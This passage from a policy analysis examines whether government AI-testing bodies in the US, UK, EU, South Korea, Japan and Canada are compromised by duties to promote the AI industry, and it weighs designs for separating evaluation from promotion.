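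Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns. If he is right, the episode is an example of a government delaying a product until its maker fixed it. But the public cannot check, because the government has not published what the concerns were or how anyone tested the fix. Security is also hard to separate from politics in this case, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since the winter.

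The Commerce Department, which is responsible for economic growth, shut down a leading American product, which a simple theory of promotional bias would not predict. Some of the pressure to reopen access came from the Treasury and the White House. Parts of the government favoured promotion and others caution, but the split was not between the Commerce Department and everyone else, and the testers were on neither side.

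In July the White House started Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV notes that the Commerce Department took part but the centre did not. Chris Fall resigned as the centre's director that month, after three months in the job. The administration gave no reason, although a department official said his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while he looked for a permanent replacement.

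If Fall was always temporary, his resignation is weak evidence of a quarrel over policy. But it left the centre under an acting head who also had to run its parent institute. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to argue with the White House about a finding, and a minister can replace him without formally dismissing anyone.

### Closer to the White House

The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA carried a Reuters summary of the report on 12 October. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

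This explanation deserves some weight, because the centre had tested a model that the government then blocked, apparently without much regard for the results, and people who work near the decision-makers are harder to ignore. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he told it to stop publishing, and the June halt came partly from the centre's own leadership.

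AP's report of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe the same plan, since both rely on unnamed people and neither names the staff involved. Critics told AP that the White House might politicise the centre's findings, or mute them to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

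The critics describe two different dangers. The White House would be promoting the industry if it softened a finding to help companies, and exercising political control if it altered one to punish a company it disliked. The informal arrangement makes both easier, because an official can ask for a change in conversation and leave no order for Congress to read. So far, the evidence of control is much stronger than that of promotion. News reports trace the removal of a director, the deletion of an announcement and the halt to publication to the White House, but no one has shown that the centre softened a test result to help a company. This is only weak reassurance, because most results are secret and such a case would probably stay hidden.

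The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology. The appointment of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the force adds another security official above the testers. But the force's stated aim is to keep the United States ahead, so it too combines security with promotion.

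AI companies also met US government officials to discuss next steps, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Under a voluntary accord from September, the companies had promised to monitor their models' capabilities and work with outside auditors. They have now committed to setting up internal teams and hiring the auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee that will judge whether they are complying is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn had already asked in AP's report what government testing was for if the largest companies were also choosing their own evaluators. A company can dismiss its auditor or limit what the auditor sees, which is one reason for government testing. But the companies' agreements with the government centre are also voluntary, so they can limit what it sees too.

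## AI bodies in the United Kingdom, the European Union and elsewhere

The US centre keeps most of its results secret, so outsiders can't tell from its record whether a duty to help companies has affected its tests. Several other governments have also placed AI evaluation close to industrial policy. The British institute publishes more than the US centre, while the European Union and South Korea have passed laws that give officials power over AI companies.

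| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Science department until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | The European Commission's digital department | A research institute under the science ministry | A technology agency under the industry ministry |
| Promotional duty | None in its stated mission, but both parents have had one | Yes, in its founding decision | The minister has one under the law that provides for the institute | The parent agency has one |
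| Evaluation task | Tests frontier models before and after release | Develops tests and evaluates general-purpose models | Studies risks and test methods | Develops test methods and guidance |
| Binding powers | None | Can evaluate models; the Commission can fine providers | None, but the minister can investigate and order corrections | None |
| Publication | Publishes selectively, with no statutory right | No right in its founding decision | No separate right in the law | Publishes guidance, with no statutory right |

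All four bodies opened between November 2023 and November 2024, and the European and Korean powers took effect only in 2026. There is also no agreed measure of an evaluator's performance. Governments report how many models they have tested, but an evaluator could test many models badly, and AI has no equivalent of the non-performing loans that researchers use to compare bank supervisors. Comparing these four bodies therefore can't establish which arrangement makes models safer. However, a single evaluator that tests well inside a promotional department would disprove the claim that promotion always prevents good testing.

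### The British institute's two parents

UK AISI is the best candidate for such a counterexample. Until July 2026 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) described its purpose partly as backing "British businesses at the forefront of new technologies". The department had set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million and designated five "AI Growth Zones" to attract investment. It listed two of its parts, an office for scientific advice and a council on regulatory reform, as functionally independent, but not UK AISI.

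The same report lists the 12 key indicators by which the department judged itself. Six were for growth and prosperity, including the number of new British technology companies worth over a billion dollars and the value of investment in research-intensive firms. Another was business adoption of AI. The only indicator for "technology you can trust" was the share of adults who had recently come across harmful content or behaviour online. None of the 12 would change if the institute found or missed a dangerous flaw in a frontier model.

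The multitask model predicts that testing will suffer under these conditions. Yet the department's top civil servant praised the institute at length and called it the world's leading government capability of its kind. Ministers seem to have valued its reputation even though they had no numerical measure of its work. That gives a promotional department a reason to protect good testers, at least while their results bring the country prestige.

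In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. AI strategy and responsibility for getting public bodies to use AI moved there too. A new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office is meant to unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Much of DSIT's work on helping technology firms went to an enlarged business department, so the move put some distance between testing and industrial policy.

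The distance is not very great. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both departments, and they jointly govern the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms. In September the government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her second job concerns security, so it doesn't require her to promote anything. It may even help, since she can raise a worrying test result with the people who write the strategy. But she also has to work closely with colleagues whose success depends on AI adoption.

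The Cabinet Office also has a greater stake than DSIT had in the government's own use of AI, because it now leads AI adoption across the civil service. If the institute finds a serious weakness in a model that thousands of officials already use, the finding embarrasses its own parent department. But a large customer has more reason than a promoter to want honest tests, since it will suffer if the product fails.

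Ministers have described the AI Security Institute's purpose in different ways. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) said the institute's work includes ensuring that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". The institute's own website gives its aim as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". In a September letter to a committee of MPs, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority". This is a ranking of sorts, but it was made in a letter, and the next minister could drop it without anyone's approval.

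No statute protects the institute from such changes. In 2024, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Media reports from the time, cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, suggested that a bill would make it an arm's-length body and turn companies' voluntary safety promises into legal duties.

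The government then changed its emphasis. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began by calling AI the defining opportunity of our generation, then said that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same reply in October to a House of Lords question about binding regulatory functions. The argument is sensible for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a medical regulator understands better than a general AI body would. It doesn't deal with a model that can find flaws in any computer system, because the model will already have been released by the time somebody misuses it.

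Parliamentary critics have since pressed this point. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that the government has focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it credits ministers with important steps on national security. The Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that another committee went further in November and called for a new regulator separate from the institute.

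### Access, gifts and agreements

Because the institute can't require companies to hand over their models, it has to stay on good terms with them. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, although companies had agreed at a summit the previous November to provide such access. By 2026 the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) nonetheless warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

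The government wants other things from the same companies. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The OpenAI agreement covered possible investment in British AI infrastructure, the use of OpenAI's models in public services, and the exchange of technical information with the institute. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre has a reason to avoid a public dispute with it over a test result, even if nobody explicitly links the two.

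The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes a newer arrangement involving larger sums, a laboratory that will use AI to detect disease outbreaks and speed up vaccine development. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, credits for using its models and access to its most capable relevant ones, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in similar help. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation, so the institute receives none of this. But the institute's parent department is setting up a project that depends on two companies for up to two-thirds of its resources, and the institute tests both companies' models.

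The companies could withdraw much of that help at little expense, since model credits cost them less to provide than their list price. The help may also be valuable, because better detection of outbreaks would reduce one of the dangers that the institute tests for. Structurally separating the two bodies would not remove the difficulty if the same ministers still oversaw both.

The AI Security Institute also has its own research partnerships. It has expanded its research with Google DeepMind, and in February 2026 it agreed to study the security of voice systems with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech, according to an institute announcement. Evaluators probably need these relationships, because a company's engineers know things about a model that no outside test will show. But such relationships are also a common route to regulatory capture, and that risk would remain even if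 the government removed the promotional role of the institute's parent department entirely.

### What the institute has found

The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by the spring of 2026, when it had over 100 technical staff. Transformer puts its total staff at more than three times that of the American centre. Budget comparisons by AP and Transformer both imply that it had roughly $80–90 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing.

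The institute's clearest results concern individual models, such as the weaknesses it found in GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to Transformer, it also has more influence inside government than the American centre, through work with the National Cyber Security Centre and with regulators. Its head at the time had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, which may have helped security officials trust the institute's results.

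In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* introduced a public assessment of trends based on two years of tests. A later study compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. According to the AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on cyber tests as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The shorter gap is a problem for companies that charge for closed models, and it means that safeguards on those models are unlikely to keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long.

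The institute's bluntest publication is its letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026. It warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also thought, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them. The letter suggests that the institute does not see its job as reassuring investors.

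But the letter is a weaker test of independence than it looks. Burnham asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it supported his plan to make AI safety the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The passages he read to MPs, transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), criticise no company by name. Burnham added that people at leading AI laboratories had told him that governments needed to intervene. The prime minister wanted this alarming conclusion published, and some of the companies may not have minded it, so we don't know what would have happened to a letter that he found inconvenient.

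The results the institute withholds are harder to assess. Ilott and Leung explained in 2024 that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. That is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to make a model help with a biological attack should stay private. But an official could also cite sensitivity to spare a company embarrassment, and nobody outside the institute would be able to tell.

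The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, criticised the arrangement on different grounds in 2024. It argued that voluntary access leaves too much control with the companies, and that testing a model in isolation reveals only part of how it will behave in a product. It wanted the evaluators to be part of a wider system with legal powers. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that they had removed bias in AI systems from the evaluator's remit. The government replied that it wanted the evaluator to concentrate on the most serious risks, especially those to national security. The dispute shows that ministers can influence an evaluator by deciding what it examines, even if they don't interfere with its results.

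### Does the British case show that a combined department can test rigorously?

The institute's record is good evidence for part of that claim. For nearly three years it worked in a department that openly promoted AI, and it still hired strong testers, got access to unreleased models and found flaws that the models' makers took seriously. In the earlier example, a body finds some share of dangerous flaws and acts on some share of those. The British case shows that the share found need not be low just because the parent department promotes AI.

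Promotional bias should do the most harm in the second share, but the case provides much less evidence there. The institute can't delay a release. The company decides whether to launch, so the institute's head has never had to choose between a launch and public safety as an aviation or nuclear regulator does. Reporting a flaw frankly is easier when doing so doesn't harm the industry.

The conflict may also have been mild because DSIT's purpose was to back British businesses, while American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Finding a flaw in a foreign model does little damage to British industry. It may even advance the government's aims, because the business committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the service of checking AI systems for others. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, though an American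 company, Alphabet, owns it. Alphabet also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Raconteur names as an example of the firms the Sovereign AI Fund was set up to invest in.

The institute would face a better test if Britain produced a frontier developer with public money invested in it, and the institute found something alarming a week before a launch. The American centre is already in that position with nearly every American model it tests. The British record therefore doesn't show that the centre could do as well with more money and permission to publish.

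### The EU AI Office

The conflict is easier to see in the European Union because the legal texts give the AI Office both duties. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the office develops tests for general-purpose models, monitors them for unforeseen risks and investigates possible breaches of the AI Act. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that contribute to the EU's competitiveness and growth, and work with start-ups to promote innovation.

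The decision lists enforcement first and calls promotion one of several "additional tasks". A lawyer might infer from that order that enforcement takes priority, but the text contains no rule for when the two conflict. The word "trustworthy" offers some protection, since the office has no duty to promote a model it considers dangerous. But the officials who would decide whether a model is trustworthy belong to the same organisation as those who want it used. The Commission describes promoting AI and addressing its risks as a "twin objective", which suggests that it sees the two as compatible.

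The office is part of DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and works under that department's annual plan. Its first staff came largely from within the department. The decision also funds the office's operations from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, which exists to build Europe's AI capacity and get more organisations to use the technology. The same source therefore pays for both testing models and promoting their use, so a manager who wants a larger testing laboratory may have to argue against colleagues who want to fund adoption.

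The European AI Office has some internal separation. The structure the Commission set out in 2024 had separate units for regulation and compliance, for AI safety, and for innovation and policy coordination, all under the same director. By the reasoning that Kirakul and colleagues apply to bank supervisors, the units' reporting lines met at a rather low level.

These arrangements have mattered more since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the office can now evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can request access to the model through the provider's interface or to the source code. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up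 to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office prepares such decisions, but the Commission takes them. In principle this is close to the advocacy model, since the investigators report to a higher body whose members have responsibilities ranging from trade to consumer protection. But the model requires two sets of advocates, and here a single department weighs safety against competitiveness before it prepares the case, so the commissioners may see only a compromise.

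Promotional bias could also make officials too strict rather than too lenient, because most of the largest providers are American and an official might want to help their European competitors. The US government, however, is pressing for leniency. American officials have repeatedly objected to European fines on technology companies, and one of the US testing centre's tasks is to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. Any decision about a large American model will have so many possible motives that it will be hard to tell how much the AI Office's promotional duty influenced it.

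### Article 70 and the Commission's own position

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each EU country to designate authorities to supervise AI systems. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must refrain from anything incompatible with their duties. Countries must also give the authorities enough money and skilled staff.

The article governs how an authority behaves and largely leaves each country to decide where the authority sits in government. It doesn't forbid an authority from having a promotional duty or sitting inside a ministry that has one. A country may organise the tasks to suit its needs, as long as its authorities respect the principles. Spain, for example, attached its new AI supervisory agency to the ministry for digital transformation. The EU's rule on separating offshore safety from oil development is much stricter.

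The independence rule in Article 70 of the EU's AI Act applies to national authorities. But the act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts that work to the AI Office. The independence rule therefore doesn't cover the supervisor of the most powerful models.

The Commission could reply that the EU treaties already make it independent, and more firmly than Article 70 does for national bodies. Its members may not take instructions from any government, which protects against, say, a French minister who wants gentle treatment for a French AI company. But this political independence doesn't address the Commission's promotional duty, which comes from its own decision of January 2024.

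Moving enforcement to a separate EU digital agency would answer this objection, but it would need new legislation and face a long-standing legal difficulty. Since a 1958 judgment, the EU's court has limited how much discretion the institutions can delegate to outside bodies, so that political choices stay with institutions that are accountable for them. In 2014, however, the court let the EU's securities regulator keep the power to ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law closely defined when it could do so. It is doubtful that lawmakers could currently define an unacceptable AI risk as closely. The Commission could separate the two duties further internally much sooner, because it wrote the founding decision, which provides for revision.

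### South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes the science ministry responsible for both supporting the AI industry and enforcing the act. The law is meant to protect people's rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. The minister can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them, and the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The law also provides for an AI safety institute, which the government had already opened in 2024 at a state-funded research institute.

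South Korea's science ministry has a more direct interest in some models than the British or European bodies do. In 2025 it chose five teams, including LG's AI laboratory and the telephone company SK Telecom, to compete to build a national foundation model with government computing power. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, previously ran LG's laboratory. If one of these models has a dangerous flaw, the ministry will be judging a project it selected and paid for. Its position is much closer to that of the old US Atomic Energy Commission than any British body's is.

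Korean civic groups complained that the law serves industry and does too little for people whom AI systems harm. Start-ups complained that its duties were vague and burdensome. The ministry responded to companies by delaying fines for at least a year and offering a help desk to explain the rules in the meantime. New laws often include such a grace period, and small firms need time to adapt, but the delay also means that the law's first year will provide almost no evidence about how strictly a promotional ministry enforces it.

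Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry, and several other ministries take part in its work. It writes guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, and has no power over companies. Japan's 2025 AI law allows the government to investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no fines, because ministers wanted to encourage AI adoption, which had been slow. Japan therefore has almost no supervisory powers to separate from promotion.

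Canada came close to creating an AI supervisor with real powers under an industry minister. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in June 2022, would have let the minister of innovation, science and industry order audits and stop the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also have published information about such a system without the company's consent, which is a stronger right to warn the public than the British institute has. The bill would have let the minister name a senior department official as AI and Data Commissioner, to help enforce the law and use any powers the minister delegated.

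Critics, including researchers at McGill University and Toronto Metropolitan University, objected that the commissioner would answer to the minister responsible for growing the industry. The government replied in a 2023 paper that a commissioner with a statutory role would be separate from the department's other activities, and that enforcement and policy should stay close together while the rules were new. The argument for keeping them close has some force, since officials who enforce a new rule quickly learn which parts of it don't work. The claim that the commissioner would be separate is hard to accept, because the minister would have appointed the commissioner from the department's own staff and could have kept any decision for himself. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the session, before Parliament had settled the question.

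## Whether AI evaluation should be separated from promotion

The argument for moving AI evaluation out of bodies that also promote the industry depends on four claims:

1. A duty to promote the industry biases what an evaluator tests, what it reports or what it does about the results.
2. This bias does harm even if the evaluator has no binding powers.
3. A separate evaluator would be less biased.
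4. The gain from reducing the bias is larger than the loss of access, talent and information.

The argument for separation holds only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). A government might still choose separation on those odds, just as people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen. But strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another.

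### Does promotion bias an evaluator?

Nobody has shown that the American centre or UK AISI softened a test result to help a company. The best evidence of bias comes from American state bank examiners, who were more lenient when local unemployment was high. Their concern for jobs did not come from a statutory duty.

A promotional duty can also reduce how much testing an evaluator does, even if it doesn't change the result of any test. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the US centre should focus on standards, which he said would "empower the proliferation of this technology", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He also had a practical reason, since the centre's parent institute is good at writing standards. But a director who followed his advice would probably assign fewer people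 to test models. The centre could then miss a flaw because nobody had looked for it, even if every test it ran was accurate.

Sceptics can reply, as Carrigan argued about offshore drilling, that the pressure comes from politicians and the agency's mandate matters little. The Commerce Department's record on chip exports gives them some support, because an export office in another department would still have answered to the same president. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell an advanced chip to approved Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

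A promotional mandate still matters because it weakens an official's best reason for refusing a minister's request. If a minister asks the head of a testing body to consider the industry's interests, the head can answer that this is not the body's job only if the body has no duty to promote the industry. Such a duty therefore seems likely to influence which tests an evaluator runs and what it publishes, though there is much less reason to think that it changes the measurements.

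### Does bias matter if nobody has to obey the evaluator?

An evaluator without powers cannot wrongly grant a permit, but its bias can still do harm because companies and ministers can act only on dangers they know about. They may also rely on a reassuring report and do less checking of their own, in which case a biased report could be worse than none.

Suppose an evaluator finds 80% of dangerous flaws and reports three-quarters of those clearly, and companies fix half of the clearly reported flaws. Companies then fix 30% of all dangerous flaws. If promotional bias explains all the unclear reports, removing it raises the share to 40%, a gain of 10 percentage points. If companies had to fix every clearly reported flaw, removing the bias would raise the share from 60% to 80%, which is twice the gain.

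If the evaluator stays biased but a new law makes companies fix 90% of the flaws it reports clearly, they fix 54% of all dangerous flaws, compared with 40% under an unbiased evaluator without the law. These numbers are invented, and with different ones separation could do more than the law. But the example gives a government reason to find out how often companies act on reports before it decides which reform to make first. Governments publish the number of models tested, but that doesn't measure how often companies act on the results.

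An advisory evaluator can make up for some of its missing power by publishing its results. AP compares AI testing with the work of the US road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The agency can also set standards, but buyers can use the crash data without waiting for a standard. A promotional duty that discouraged publication would therefore remove much of an advisory evaluator's influence.

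### Would a separate evaluator be less biased?

Removing an agency's duty to promote an industry can leave most other causes of leniency in place. A separate AI evaluator would still need the companies' cooperation, and its staff might hope to work for them later. It would also belong to a government that wants the industry to grow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept some of its predecessor's promotional outlook, and the FAA treated the companies it regulated as customers even after it lost its duty to promote air commerce.

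Protecting a new agency from the president has also become harder in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, constrain the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. *Slaughter* arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The president might therefore be able to fire the head of a stand-alone American evaluator over an unwelcome report, even if the agency had no duty to promote AI.

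British law allows stronger protection, but a government has to put it in place. The Tony Blair Institute gives the example of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body set up in 2018, which was less effective because it never gained the independence the government had intended. A better model may be the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. The Guardian is legally independent of the health department but only issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office has the power to enforce data-protection law.

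Even a weakly protected evaluator might be somewhat less biased if testing were its only job. Its head would have no adoption programme to defend, and a minister who wanted leniency would have to ask someone who had no part in the department's promotional work. That would make quiet compromises harder, but it wouldn't protect the evaluator from a government determined to control it.

### Would separation lose too much?

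Companies may give testers access because the testers are not regulators. The Tony Blair Institute recommended in a 2024 paper that UK AISI should not become a regulator, since it would lose its position as a trusted technical body. But the same paper recommended making UK AISI an independent body with limited political control. The worry about trust is an objection to giving evaluators regulatory powers, and a government could separate an evaluator from promotion without giving it those powers.

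A stronger version of the access objection is that companies have reasons to stay on good terms with a promotional department's testers, because the department can offer them contracts, help with exports and support against foreign regulation. A separate evaluator can offer little except expertise. Some companies would value that enough to cooperate, particularly if they feared being blamed for an attack, but others might not.

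A legal right of access would solve part of this problem. It would give the evaluator the model and some documents, though probably not the informal advice of engineers who suspect that something is wrong. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. It proposes that companies make multi-year commitments covering both money and access, including access to models used only inside the company. Putting both in the same agreement would make it harder for a company to withdraw either quietly.

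Money may be a bigger problem. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the US centre and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the amount to $100 million and removing the cap, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. According to Transformer, a House rule on spending also limited the amount to $20 million.

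A stand-alone agency would need its own lawyers, recruiters and secure offices. If these cost $8 million a year, they would take up 80% of the $10 million the centre regularly gets, but only 8% of a $100 million budget. Separating the centre on its present budget would therefore probably leave it doing less testing. A government that wants a separate evaluator should increase the budget before the separation or at the same time.

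The loss of information should be easier to limit. Obernolte wants the centre's evaluations to help the regulators of particular industries, and a separate evaluator could do this if the law required it to share results with them. Informal contact is harder to replace. Testers who leave a standards institute will have fewer chance conversations with its measurement scientists, which matters because the science of AI testing still needs a lot of work.

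### How far nuclear power and banking are a guide

AI differs from the older industries in ways that affect this argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect, and develops in ways that are hard to predict. Hatz replies that history can still provide warnings, even where copying an old policy would fail. That seems right for separating evaluation from promotion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's early years are a warning that officials take their habits with them to a new agency, but we can't use the rise in German banks' risk weights after 2014 to estimate how much stricter a separate AI evaluator would be.

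Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an evaluator in conflict with one of them may lose access to a large part of the industry. The German study also found that national supervisors had been lenient mainly towards large banks, and nearly every frontier developer is large or has a large owner. On the other hand, a fairly small staff can get to know a handful of companies well. Researchers will have more trouble measuring the effects of a reform, because they won't have hundreds of similar firms to compare.

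The speed of AI development increases the pressure to let a launch go ahead. A reactor may run for 40 years, so a month's delay is a small fraction of its working life. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, the same delay takes away a sixth of its lead. Speed also makes reorganisation riskier, because companies may release several generations of models while a new agency is still hiring.

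Measurement in AI is much less mature than in banking. Models reach top scores on existing tests, results come without clearly stated uncertainty, and a model can change after its test, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. A biased evaluator can exploit these weaknesses by calling an alarming result preliminary, which strengthens the case for separation. But an unbiased evaluator will also find it harder to convince a company that a result is right, so separation might change fewer launches than it would in an industry with better tests.

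AI test results can be dangerous in themselves because they could, for example, help someone break into a power station. Bank examiners also keep many findings confidential, but a finding about a bank's capital doesn't carry that risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Keeping results secret also has drawbacks. Two works in Hatz's review use the early nuclear period to argue that secrets leak and that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations. Secrecy would also limit what a separate evaluator could publish, and publication is the main way an evaluator without powers can put pressure on a company.

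### The designs on offer

The table compares the main designs. Some entries are inferences from where the evaluator would sit in government.

| Design | Who appoints its head | Who pays | How it gets access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked mandates in the present US centre | The administration | Congress | Companies agree | The administration |
| A move within the Commerce Department | The administration | Congress, up to $100 million a year in one draft | Companies agree, but large developers also need a licensed auditor | The Commerce Secretary |
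| A move to another US department | The administration | Congress | Companies agree, unless a law requires access | The new department |
| Compulsory reviews by the National Security Agency (NSA) | The president | Congress | The law requires it | The NSA, probably with much secrecy |
| A stand-alone UK regulator | Probably ministers | Parliament, or fees from developers | The law could require it | The regulator, if the law protects this right |
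| An industry-funded US body | Its board | AI companies | Voluntary at first, later a condition of launching in the US | The body, except for classified findings |
| Accredited outside evaluators | Each evaluator appoints its own | AI companies, through a common fund | Companies opt in, unless a law requires audits | The accrediting body's rules |

In most of the American designs, the administration in office would still choose the head of the evaluator. The designs differ more in who pays and whether a company can refuse access.

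Ranking the centre's mandates would need the least reorganisation. The Commerce Secretary could instruct the existing centre to put detecting serious dangers first, and to help companies only where this did not interfere. A later secretary could withdraw that instruction, so writing the ranking into statute would be safer. The ranking would work better if the centre also had to publish a short, non-sensitive notice whenever it found a serious flaw that a company had not fixed before launch. Outsiders could then check whether the centre was following the ranking.

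Bills to write the centre into law could instead make its mixed duties permanent. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced in February 2026, would give the centre a legal basis within NIST and combine testing and safeguards with innovation prizes and a review of federal rules that may hold AI back. One sponsor, Maria Cantwell, said the testing would ensure that the United States leads in innovation and competitiveness, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A Senate committee approved an earlier version of the bill in 2024. The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would include both aims in the centre's name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

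Writing the centre into law would still be useful because it would make the centre harder to abolish. Obernolte argues that it is unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency. His bill also requires a study of whether the centre needs more money and authority, and of whether to move it to a different office in the Commerce Department or make it a stand-alone agency there. It makes sense to study relocation and funding together, since a move without more money could reduce testing.

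The move within Commerce comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The centre would leave NIST and license the private organisations that audit developers. According to Transformer, large developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The centre would therefore supervise the auditors, but developers would remain free to launch.

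The draft would make NIST and the Energy Department jointly responsible for promoting American AI standards abroad. If the centre left NIST, some of this promotional work might stay there, which would separate it from the testing, though only within one department.

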